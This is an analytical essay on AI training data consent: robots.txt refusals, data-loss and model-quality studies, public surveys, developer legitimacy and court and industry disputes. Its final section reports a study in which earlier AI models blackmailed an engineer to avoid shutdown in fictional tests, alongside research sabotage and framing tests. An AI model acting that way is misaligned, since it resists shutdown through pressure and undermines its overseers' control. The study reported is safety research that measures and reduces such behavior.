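Suppose 1,000 people have posted on the illness forum. Its robots.txt has no rule about AI, but its guidelines forbid using posts for AI training. Cui and colleagues found that more than half of the sites whose terms forbid AI training did not fully block GPTBot, so this mismatch is common. Privately, 600 members object to training and 400 would accept it. The developer can't see these numbers, but we can use them to compare the mistakes it could make.

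| Decision rule | What the developer does | Objectors whose posts it uses | Willing members it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only | Trains on every post | 600 | 0 |
| Written rules | Leaves out the forum | 0 | 400 |
| Ask the moderators | Follows their answer | 600 if they agree, 0 if they refuse | 0 if they agree, 400 if they refuse |
| Opt-in | Uses posts only from members who say yes | 0 | 360, if a tenth of the willing members reply |

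A developer that looks only at signals risks mistaking the operator's silence for the members' permission. Some researchers work roughly this way. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 137,154 Reddit posts, excluded deleted posts and any marked "not robot indexable". This approach is easy and consistent, but in the forum's case it misjudges what most members want.

A developer who follows written rules avoids that mistake here, but may enforce a rule that is out of date, copied from a template or about something else. *AI Rules?* (2024) found that 4,251 of the 99,969 Reddit communities with published rules had rules about AI in November 2024. The study looked at rules about AI-generated content, such as bans on posting AI-made pictures. A program that searched for "no AI" could easily mistake such a ban for a refusal of training. About 96 percent of the communities had no AI rule,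 so following written rules would not tell a developer what most of them want.

A developer could ask the moderators to clear up an ambiguous rule, but may mistake their opinion for the members'. The moderators might try to reduce that risk by consenting only if members can opt out. If the 600 objectors opted out at the rate suggested by the artists' figures (17 out of 75), only about 136 would do so, and the developer would still use the posts of the other 464.

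Opt-in protects members who object, but it leaves out willing members who never see the request or never answer it. It can also bias the sample. *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon* (2026) drew on the opt-in directories of two servers and acknowledges that this omitted unlisted accounts and other servers. On the illness forum, people who recovered and left would probably not reply, so a model might learn mostly from those who are still ill.

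The developer doesn't need to know the exact split to choose between these errors. With 600 objectors, leaving out the forum is better if the harm to each objector is more than two thirds of the value of each willing member's posts. With 100 objectors, the harm would have to be more than nine times that value. Either condition could easily hold for stories about illness.

In this case the developer should follow the guidelines and leave the forum out. The ban is specific, and the members' disagreement doesn't justify overriding it. If the developer wants the posts, it can ask the moderators to hold a private ballot on lifting the ban, and then use only the posts of members who opt in. A forum with no written rule and no moderator who replies is much harder to judge. The objection mostly holds there for ordinary posts, but the developer can still leave out sensitive ones because it doesn't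 know what the community wants.

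## What honoring refusals costs in data and model quality

Leaving one illness forum out of a training corpus makes almost no difference to a developer, but honoring every refusal means leaving out many large, well-edited sites. How much worse the developer's models get depends on how much text the excluded sites hold and how well other pages can replace it.

### How much text site owners have refused

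In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited about 14,000 web domains behind three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all drawn from Common Crawl. They used the Internet Archive's old copies of each site to track its robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. By the end of that period, sites that fully blocked at least one AI developer's or web archive's crawler held more than 5 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words) in C4. Among C4's largest and most actively maintained sources, the share was over 28 percent. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4.

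The gap between 5 and 28 percent comes from differences in the kinds of site each figure covers. About half of the largest sources are news sites or periodicals, and many large sources carry advertisements or have a paywall, so they have income to protect. Most of the web consists of small organisations' pages, blogs and shops. In a random sample of domains, only 3.4 percent had a restrictive robots.txt.

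The 45 percent figure is higher because it covers any terms that forbid crawling or AI use, including old scraping bans written without language models in mind. Terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. The estimate is also rough. When Longpre and colleagues extrapolated from their samples to all of C4, the 95 percent interval for restrictive terms ran from about 28 to 58 percent.

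A site also counts towards the 28 percent if it blocks just one of the organisations in the audit. Sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9 percent of the tokens in C4's largest sources, while sites that blocked Common Crawl held 13.3 percent and sites that blocked Meta held 4.1 percent. A company that obeyed only the rules for its own crawler would have lost much less text if few site operators had heard of it.

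These figures are now more than two years old. Refusals in robots.txt covered about 1 percent of the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. When the Apertus team checked robots.txt files in January 2025, it had to remove about 8 percent of its English tokens and 4 percent of its multilingual ones, according to Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, reports that in August and September 2025, 10.6 percent of the million most visited websites fully blocked GPTBot, as did 25.2 percent of the top thousand. These are shares of sites, so they aren't directly comparable with the audit's shares of text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sampled FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. In their sample, more than 20 percent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains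 that had since closed those pages to Common Crawl. The sample included only popular domains, which refuse more often, so the share for the whole collection is probably lower.

None of these counts would include the illness forum if it had stated its wishes only in conversation. But the audit gives a rough upper limit on how much data a developer could lose by honoring such wishes. Sites that mainly host users' contributions, such as forums, social networks and blog hosts, held about 28 percent of the tokens in C4 and 37 percent in Dolma, with wide margins of error. A developer that asked these communities for permission would lose less, because some would agree.

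### The compliance gap in small models

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what refusals in robots.txt do to a model. They call the effect the data compliance gap:

compliance gap = score with all data − score without the refused sources

A positive gap means that honoring refusals made the model worse, but only if the two models are the same in every other way.

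The team started with FineWeb-Edu and removed every site whose robots.txt blocked at least one of the main AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8 percent. It then trained one model on the full collection and another on the reduced one. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Over ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 and the compliant model averaged 42.8.

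The compliant model's lead doesn't show that honoring refusals improves models, because it comes from one test, WinoGrande. The compliant model scored 57.5 on that test and the other model scored 52.2, while guessing would score 50. Without WinoGrande, the compliant model averages 41.1 and the other averages 41.4. A difference that changes sign when one test is removed is probably noise, so the general gap was probably close to zero at this size.

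The compliant model did noticeably worse in two areas of a separate test of factual knowledge, one covering facts from tables and lists and the other using statements altered to mislead a model.

Fan and colleagues also tested what would happen if every news publisher refused. They removed 1,158 news sites from the compliant data, another 4 percent of the tokens, and the average barely changed, to 42.6. They think other sites supply most of the same facts, partly by republishing the articles. Some refused text remained in the compliant data through such copies. In the full collection, 0.354 percent of documents shared a long passage with a New York Times article, compared with 0.267 percent in the compliant one. The experiment therefore measures the loss from obeying robots.txt site by site, and removing every copy of a refused article might cause a larger loss.

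The design also doesn't measure the possible effect of having less text. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the compliant one went without some kinds of pages but didn't train any less. If a company that already trains on nearly everything it can collect honored refusals, it would have to use less text or repeat some of it.

For specialist knowledge, the team took a compliant model near the end of its training and finished it with or without the refused sites from one field. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, the results for medicine were:

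| Test | Without refused medical sites | With them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from biomedical research | 61.4 | 63.0 | 1.6 |
| Claims about public health and science | 44.5 | 46.9 | 2.4 |

Excluding refused news sites or refused mathematics and science sites made no consistent difference. This may be partly because each of these two groups held less than 1.5 billion tokens, compared with about 10 billion for the medical sites, which included WebMD and Healthline. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the medical gaps were −0.4 and 0.6. The gap therefore seems to grow with training, although a caption in the paper describes it as less prominent in longer runs.

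These medical sites belong to publishers, and the test questions come from research papers and fact-checks. A model trained without anything patients have written about coming off a drug could therefore score just as well. Similarly, none of the ten standard tests measures how well a model writes a story, so the loss in quality from leaving out the fan fiction on Archive of Our Own is unknown. That loss could affect many users. Longpre and colleagues found that more than 30 percent of requests in a sample of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 were for creative writing, while fewer than 1 percent concerned news, though the sample came from a site with a technical audience and may not be typical.

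The compliant model also reproduced slightly less of the Times's wording, which benefits people who worry that a model will repeat their posts. But it retained fewer of the facts too, answering 27.5 percent of questions about the articles correctly, compared with 28.9 percent for the other model and 25 percent for guessing.

The largest uncertainty is the effect of model size. Larger models memorize more of their training data, so they may lose more when a source is removed. Fan and colleagues recommend that developers obey robots.txt, but they leave open whether the gap in quality stays small in larger models.

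### What larger projects achieved

Apertus is a much larger model whose team also applied refusals to older crawls. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared them with other models, including the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, before any of the models was trained to follow instructions.

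| Model | Average on general language tests | Average on factual knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The smaller Apertus model is competitive on both general language and factual knowledge. The larger one does about as well as Llama on general language, but on factual knowledge it scores almost eight points below Llama and nearly fourteen below Qwen.

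Refusals might explain some of that, since a larger model has more room for the facts in the missing sources. But Apertus also differs in other ways. About 40 percent of its training text is not in English, and the team filtered out toxic pages and used a training method designed to limit memorisation. To measure the compliance gap, someone would have to pay for a second full training run of a 70-billion-parameter model, changing nothing except to remove the robots.txt filter.

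Apertus uses a page unless its site has refused, whereas the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus, uses only texts that nobody owns or whose owners have already given permission. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Common Pile v0.1* that every text must be in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They rejected licences that forbid commercial use, and left out whole sources when they doubted that the real owner had chosen the licence. To find suitable web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons labels, then checked the thousand largest domains by hand.

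The fairest test of the Common Pile compared small models that differed only in their data, each with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens. The model trained on ordinary web text from FineWeb, which isn't filtered by licence, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model did best on two tests of academic and scientific knowledge, and it beat models trained on three earlier collections of openly licensed text on every test.

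Kandpal and colleagues then trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. It beat older models of the same size and training length, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests, with its widest lead on programming. It did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests about everyday situations. They suggest this is because the corpus has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. People seldom attach an open licence to such pages, so a permission-first rule excludes much of what online communities produce.

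Quantity is a problem too. To train a second version of Comma on two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion, beat both versions on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues warn that models trained on such different numbers of tokens can't be compared reliably, but the Common Pile has far too little openly licensed text for a company that wants to train on 36 trillion tokens.

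An open licence also isn't the same as agreement to AI training. Volunteers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, publish their answers under a licence that allows reuse with credit, so the Common Pile includes them. Fan and colleagues, however, removed stackexchange.com because its robots.txt disallowed AI crawlers. Neither selecting data by licence nor filtering it by robots.txt involves asking the volunteers what they think of AI training.

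BigCode, an open project that builds models for programming, came closer to asking for consent. Its StarCoderData collection contains GitHub code whose licences allow wide reuse, minus the files of programmers who opted out. Apertus learned much of its programming from this collection, so those opt-outs apply to it too. Programmers can only opt out if they know their files are in the collection, so the method depends on developers publishing what they train on. Comma's strong programming scores suggest that there is enough openly licensed code to train a model that programs well, though they don't isolate the effect of the opt-outs.

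### Which sources remain

Refusals could also change what a corpus contains without making it much smaller. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent by January 2024, then grew more slowly.

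The difference in actual access may be smaller, because misinformation sites rarely state a refusal but some still block crawlers at the server. When the team requested each site's homepage under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites blocked the request.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern in politics. Among news outlets, 58.0 percent of politically neutral ones blocked GPTBot, as did 19.6 percent of left-leaning ones and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. They also sorted about 15,000 domains by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. Of the domains with a mixed audience, 18.5 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7 percent of those with a strongly Democratic or strongly Republican audience.

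Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then looked for the effect in a real corpus, FineWeb. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of its tokens from strongly partisan domains rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent. They say they do not infer that refusals caused the rise. Its size is also uncertain, because a relative increase of about 12 percent is hard to reconcile with the increases they report elsewhere of 54.6 percent for left-wing domains and 43.5 percent for right-wing ones between the periods before and after 2023.

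Both teams worry that models will become less accurate or more partisan, but neither trained a model to test this. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues say they did not evaluate training data and make no claims about how models behave. The evidence on quality is mildly reassuring. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no fall in FineWeb's educational quality, and Fan and colleagues found no loss on tests of recent and political facts when they removed news sites. Neither result rules out a change in political slant.

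A developer can partly correct the mix without using any refused page. Leaving out about 15 percent of the tokens from partisan domains would bring their share of the text back from 31.0 to 27.7 percent, but it wouldn't restore the reporting that only a refusing newspaper had. A developer that applies today's refusals to old crawls loses more, because it also removes articles from the years when those newspapers allowed crawling.

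### Who bears the cost

Large companies can pay for some of the text that refusals would otherwise deny them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, Le Monde and other newspapers disallowed popular AI crawlers but admitted OpenAI's. They attribute this exception to licensing agreements. When such a newspaper refuses, OpenAI can negotiate a price, but a small developer that can't afford a licence has to do without the text or ignore the refusal.

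Small developers have had the advantage that few site operators know their crawlers' names, so fewer sites block them. In April 2024, sites that blocked the Canadian company Cohere held 4.9 percent of the tokens in C4's largest sources, less than a fifth of the share held by sites that blocked OpenAI. A small developer loses this advantage if it takes its text from Common Crawl, whose crawler many more sites block. It would also lose the advantage if it chose to honor the October 2026 policy token.

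Academic researchers depend on Common Crawl even more. Longpre and colleagues report that more than 10,000 research articles cite it, in fields well beyond AI. When a site blocked any of the other organisations in their audit, it also blocked Common Crawl 83.4 percent of the time and the Internet Archive 32.3 percent. They conclude that academics and non-profits have become "secondary victims" of a dispute between creators and mostly commercial developers. The blocking rates make this plausible, but the audit did not measure how many research projects failed or changed as a result. European law lets research organisations copy pages even when the owner has refused, but a university that can't afford its own crawler gains little from that right if Common Crawl never collected the page.

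Public institutions can still build models under strict rules, as Swiss universities and a national supercomputing centre did with Apertus. Permission can even help researchers share their data. Kandpal and colleagues point out that developers who train on unlicensed text often can't share it, and that published datasets such as the Pile, an earlier corpus, have drawn takedown notices. Kandpal and colleagues could release all of the Common Pile for others to inspect.

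When a site refuses to be archived, it leaves a gap in the historical record. The audit would have been impossible without the Internet Archive's old copies of robots.txt files. Fan and colleagues made a timeline of when major sites refused AI crawlers, but had to omit The Guardian because they couldn't retrieve its history from the Archive.

Much of this damage is avoidable, because many operators who block an archive only want to stop AI training. The policy token lets them refuse training and still admit CCBot, so historians and linguists keep access to the page. But operators who doubt that developers will check for the token before training on an archived copy still have a reason to block CCBot.

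## Whether consent practices affect the legitimacy of developers

Some site operators block even a non-profit archive because they don't trust what AI companies will do with its copies. Their distrust concerns the companies' legitimacy, or their standing to act as they do. A developer is legitimate in the sociological sense if people accept its conduct, and in the normative sense if good reasons justify that conduct. It can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, people may willingly use a chatbot because they have never heard how its developer treated a patients' forum.

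### What people say about training without permission

The most direct evidence is a small survey in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), which asked members of the public and AI practitioners whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Most people in both groups said no, but practitioners were much more likely than the public to say yes. Loakman and Lin suggest this is because practitioners know how slow and expensive it is to find rights holders, and because their pay and careers may benefit from faster work. They did not test either explanation.

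Larger surveys have asked about related worries. Verasight's *People worry about ethics in AI training data* covers American adults, and Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), written for the campaign group SafeAI.org.au, covers Australians. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* reports the responses to the British government's early 2025 public consultation on its plans for copyright and AI.

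| Source | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loakman and Lin | 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, 2025 | Whether companies may train on public data without explicit consent | 90% against, 4% in favor |
| Loakman and Lin | 76 AI practitioners, mostly in Europe, 2025 | The same question | 64% against, 31% in favor |
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | How concerned they were about "Ethical sourcing of AI training data" | 77% at least somewhat concerned, 12% not at all |
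| Talbot Mills Research | 2,010 Australian adults, January 2026 | How concerned they were about "Copyright issues stemming from the training that AI models require" | 72% concerned |
| TechRadar | About 10,000 people who chose to respond | The British government's consultation | Over 88% wanted explicit permission, 3% backed the government's preferred plan |

The highest percentages come from the least representative samples. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. In the British consultation, people whose income depends on copyright had the most reason to respond.

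The Verasight survey offered three levels of concern and only one option for no concern. The 77 percent who expressed concern included 29 percent of the sample who were only somewhat concerned, so a little under half of the sample was very or extremely concerned. Australians worried less about copyright than about misinformation or cyber-crime, which each concerned 84 percent.

Survey wording can also make agreement look stronger than it is. The Ethical Tech Project's *Consumers Are Calling for Data Freedom* reports that 79 percent of respondents chose the statement that people should own and control their personal data over one saying that legally available data "is fair to use". A respondent who wanted control over her medical records but thought developers may train on public recipes would still have had to choose one statement.

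Authors, who have more at stake, often accept training on certain conditions. Publishers Weekly reports on a survey of 13,574 members of a British society that collects licence fees for writers. Many would accept training if they had given permission (91 percent), received fair pay (96 percent) and got credit (87 percent). About 81 percent welcomed a collective licence. Creative workers in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) also wanted to know how long a company would keep their work, and their decisions about consent could change as the technology advanced.

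These surveys show that many people disapprove of training without permission, but not that they deny a company any right to build AI. The questions also concern copyright or data in general. Someone who wants novelists to be paid may have no opinion on whether a developer should follow an illness forum's rule about asking permission.

### Whether distrust changes what people use

Worries about data do not seem to keep people away from AI, since heavy users are about as worried as people who never use it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, 69 percent of heavy users and 68 percent of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years. The groups differed much more about AI's overall effect on the country, which 29 percent of heavy users and 54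 percent of non-users expected to be negative.

S&P Global (2026) found a similar mix of concern and use. In its survey, 54 percent of US consumers had used generative AI, and consumers' most common concern about its future was the risk to their data privacy.

Both surveys suggest that privacy worries alone don't stop many people from using AI. They don't show whether a particular developer loses users over its data practices, because a person who leaves one chatbot for another after a scandal still counts as a user. "Privacy and data security" also covers hacking and surveillance, which have little to do with training on public posts.

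People also can't react to a practice they haven't noticed. The Cologne court that let Meta train on public posts gave weight to Meta's notice to users. But in a poll by the privacy group noyb, only 39 percent of Facebook users, and 21 percent of those aged 16 to 30, remembered the email, according to Decision Marketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy*. Noyb campaigns against Meta's policy, but such low recall is plausible for an email about terms.

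So far, then, there is good evidence of disapproval and little evidence that it changes which AI products people use.

### The argument from keeping commitments

A developer could keep all its users and still lack legitimacy in the normative sense. The argument that consent matters here runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers decide what their models will refuse to do and which risks are acceptable. Their decisions affect many people who had no say in them.
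2. A company that sets such limits for others needs a better justification than having built the technology.
3. Part of the justification developers offer is that they will keep their commitments, for example to test a model before releasing it.
4. Outsiders can't check most of these commitments, because the evidence is inside the company.
5. Outsiders therefore have to judge a developer partly by conduct they can observe. Data collection happens early, affects people with little power over the developer, and leaves traces in server logs and published datasets.

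If a developer knows what a community wants and ignores it even though complying would be easy, outsiders have a reason to doubt the developer's other promises.

The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog support part of this argument in *The Great Scrape*. They contend that AI companies' scraping conflicts with many privacy laws and can harm individuals and society. On Solove's blog, TeachPrivacy, they add that scrapers act as if everything public were free to take, although privacy law regularly protects public information. If they are right, a developer can't excuse its treatment of the forum just by pointing out that the page was open. But their argument is about privacy law, and it doesn't by itself show that a company which scrapes carelessly should not be trusted to set the limits of AI.

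How much outsiders can learn from a developer's data practices depends on whether anyone was watching. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that a developer keeps its commitments when unobserved. If a developer that does so would act in a certain way with probability a, and one that doesn't would act that way with probability b, then seeing the action changes the outsider's estimate from one half to

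a / (a + b)

With invented but plausible probabilities, this gives:

| What the outsider sees | a | b | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer obeys robots.txt | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| The developer ignores robots.txt | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| The developer honors an unwritten norm | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| The developer disregards an unwritten norm | 40% | 90% | 31% |

Obeying robots.txt is only weak evidence that a company is reliable, because a violation could show up in server logs and even an unreliable company would probably comply. Honoring an unwritten norm is much better evidence, provided the company didn't do it for publicity.

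The weakest step in the argument is inferring how a company treats its other commitments from its data practices. A company might treat copyright as a matter for its lawyers and still take its safety tests seriously. Even within data collection, one practice can be a poor guide to another. Anthropic's crawler stayed out of closed test sites, but the company had earlier taken millions of books from pirate websites.

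### Benefits, law and vetoes

Some theories of authority don't require consent. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. On this view, a developer's limits on medical advice could be legitimate if they protect patients better than the patients' own judgment would, regardless of how the developer obtained its training data.

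Another philosopher, A. John Simmons, argued that an institution can do enough good to justify its existence without having a right to rule a particular person, which he thought required that person's consent. Raz and Simmons wrote mainly about states, and a chatbot's users can leave more easily than a country's citizens. But the woman who posted on the illness forum may never have used the chatbot, and she can't remove her story from it by closing an account.

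A developer can also appeal to the law. European lawmakers permitted text mining unless the owner refuses, and US judges have mostly ruled for developers on training so far. Citizens can vote for lawmakers who would change these rules, but nobody outside the forum can vote on what its members expect. This difference is a strong reason to prefer legislation to each company's own ethics, though a weaker one where lawmakers have not settled the matter. In the Annenberg survey, 68 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

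The Australian research gives the democratic argument some support. When Talbot Mills Research asked who should be most responsible for managing AI's risks, 38 percent chose the government and 27 percent chose technology companies and AI providers. In May 2026, it showed six focus groups a proposal modelled on radio, in which AI companies would pay a capped fee for distribution to artists, and all six saw it as a fair compromise. Such a scheme could pay artists without asking each one for permission, so people who dislike training without consent may still accept a public bargain that doesn't require it. However, payment would address much of a musician's complaint but very little of the woman's.

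Letting every community veto the use of its posts would create its own legitimacy problem. An essay in Real Life points out that researchers, journalists and activists scrape websites to study groups such as landlords and white supremacists. Those groups could use a veto to block such investigations. Even a sympathetic community would be deciding for outsiders who might benefit from its posts but have no say in the decision.

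This objection to a veto is convincing, but a developer can give weight to a community's wishes without treating them as binding. It could follow the patients' rule because the rule protects sick people, and reject the white supremacists' rule because studying them protects others. But the developer would then decide which communities deserve respect, which is the kind of unaccountable power that the argument from commitments is meant to question. It could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons and letting someone independent hear appeals.

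### The authors' settlement

Anthropic's use of pirated books has led to the largest known payment in a US copyright case. On 20 July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved a $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers. According to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and owners had claimed about 91 percent of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that Martínez-Olguín rejected arguments that the amount was too small.

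The settlement is poor evidence that companies pay for ignoring consent, because only Anthropic's piracy led to the payment. Judge Alsup allowed the training, and also the scanning of books that Anthropic had bought, although the authors had agreed to neither.

The case did not involve crawling, and members of the illness forum would struggle to bring a similar one. US copyright law generally allows fixed damages for each work only if the owner registered it in time, and few people register forum posts.

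### Resistance to Meta's terms

Publishers made Meta back down much faster. *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that publishers' groups around the world sent letters of protest on 22 October. Meta postponed its new business terms the next day, three weeks after Nieman Lab first reported on them. Tameez reports that the UK's competition regulator then opened an investigation, and that a Democratic and a Republican senator each asked Meta to withdraw the terms.

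One of the letters is News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), written on behalf of more than 2,000 American publishers. Like the Norwegian media companies, the alliance objected that publishers could refuse only by leaving. It wanted publishers to be able to opt in to scraping separately and to know which bots Meta would use.

Participants in the Australian focus groups made a similar point about workers who agree to surveillance to keep their jobs. One said, "There's consent, and then there's, you know, consent."

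The publishers also wanted Meta to put its promises in writing. Meta said they could still use robots.txt, but the alliance answered that the terms didn't commit Meta to obeying it. Publishers generally have to allow Meta's advertising crawler for their ads to work, and the terms didn't limit what Meta could do with the pages that crawler collected. The writer Nick Heer was scathing about Meta's public assurances, suggesting in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026) that a promise from Meta is worth only as much as the public's trust in the company. The dispute illustrates the argument from commitments, because critics gave Meta little credit for a promise they couldn't enforce.

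Consent was only part of the dispute. The alliance cited an estimate that Meta already owes US publishers nearly $2 billion a year for news. It also feared that the terms would undermine the market for licences. The UK regulator was concerned that Meta was imposing unfair trading conditions. Publishers also had lawyers, political allies and advertising budgets.

Ordinary users had much less leverage than the publishers. Ortutay and Ciobanu note that Meta can already train AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The publishers' win was limited, since Meta's older advertising terms stayed in force.

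### Communities behind logins

Communities and the companies that host them can also respond by closing their pages. On 29 October 2026, Reddit announced that it would become a mainly logged-in site. In *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, Fischer (2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told Axios in an interview that he wanted to improve the site for users, sell more effective advertising and stop bots from scraping its data.

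The commercial reasons could explain the decision even if Reddit had no concern about scraping. Logged-in users are about five times as engaged as other visitors, and together with app users they bring in more than 80 percent of Reddit's revenue. Traffic from search engines had also fallen sharply, so Reddit had less to lose by turning away people without accounts.

Scraping probably played some part, though. Reddit told Axios that most unauthorised scraping takes pages visible without a login. Reddit staff also announced that RSS feeds, which let programs follow new posts, would end on 13 November because of scraping and abuse, and that the remaining public API access would end in March 2027 (Heer, 2026, *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*).

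Heer finds only two of Huffman's three reasons believable, and says Reddit is not acting out of respect for its users' contributions. Reddit's licensing supports his view, since the company will continue to sell access to members' posts. Its revenue outside advertising, which includes data licences, reached $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 35 percent in a year. That is far less than the $847 million from advertising, but a licence is worth more when buyers can't get the same posts for free. Requiring a login protects Reddit's right to sell posts without giving members a say in who buys them.

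*Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that many users also objected to the plan, and that nearly 59 percent of Reddit's daily visitors in the third quarter were logged out. In Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026), Cornell researcher Sarah Gilbert says that people used to reading without taking part will be left out of communities. Reddit will still show logged-out visitors its homepage and any page they reach through a search engine or a shared link, so the change may shut out fewer readers than its critics fear.

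The writers who locked their stories on Archive of Our Own after the 2025 scrape are better evidence that a breach of consent can make a community withdraw. They earned nothing from visits or data licences, so money doesn't explain their decision. If the illness forum's members locked their threads, a developer that had already copied them would lose only the new posts, but newly diagnosed patients would no longer find any of the threads through a search engine.

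## Whether consent practices affect how models behave

A developer that asks the illness forum's members for permission treats them better than one that doesn't, but its models won't necessarily be better aligned (behave more as they are supposed to). A company could get permission for every page and still train a chatbot that flatters its users. Even if companies that asked permission had better-behaved models, asking might not be the reason, because a careful company would probably also work harder on safety training.

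Consent can affect how a model behaves only if it changes the training data or the behavior the developer trains for. Training on the same text with or without permission would produce the same model, apart from random variation. Honoring refusals can change the mix of sources, for example, because reputable news sites refuse crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. A model might also learn from reports of how its developer treats people, or from corrupted text that angry site owners publish. A developer that takes refusals seriously might also train its agents to respect them.

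The evidence that consent improves alignment is indirect. A direct test would compare the behavior of models that differed only in how their developer had treated authors, or in what their training data included about that treatment. Fan and colleagues trained models on data with and without sites that refuse AI crawlers, but they tested knowledge, reasoning and copying, not misconduct. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested whether training on documents about AI affects a model's behavior, but those documents were not about the treatment of authors.

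### Learning from a developer's conduct

Training data collected from the web in 2026 probably includes reports of Anthropic's settlement with authors and the dispute over Meta's business terms. If such reports shaped what a model learned about how an AI should act, a developer's treatment of authors could affect how its models behave.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this idea. Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Their safety training had consisted mostly of chats and rarely covered tool use. The paper concludes that in tool-use situations the models fell back on what they had learned from the web, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other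 than Claude.

To change these expectations, the team used a language model to write documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The team also generated stories in which AIs behave well, none of them aimed at the blackmail test. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good responses.

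Explaining the reasons for good behavior also helped. When the team trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, its average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1 percent. The team matched that result with a set one twenty-eighth the size, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical problems. One sample topic was a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, but the three tests covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes, not respect for authors.

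These results show that text can change how a model acts in situations the text never mentions, but they don't show that data consent has this effect. The documents described how an AI should behave, while news about scraping describes how a company behaves, and a model might not imitate the company. Kutasov and colleagues found that, even after this training, a model gave different answers about Claude's beliefs and its own. If a model doesn't fully adopt a character written for it, it seems even less likely to adopt its developer's habits.

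News about a developer would also be a tiny part of the training data. If journalists wrote 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each about one company's treatment of authors, those articles would make up one in every 1.5 million tokens of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the size used for Apertus. By contrast, Anthropic's team trained on its documents in a separate stage.

Any effect would also depend more on the text a model learns from than on how its developer behaved. If a developer privately asked the forum's moderators for permission and accepted their refusal, there might be no text about it for a model to learn from. Another developer could, without asking any patients for permission, generate thousands of stories about a company that respects patients' wishes and train a model on them.

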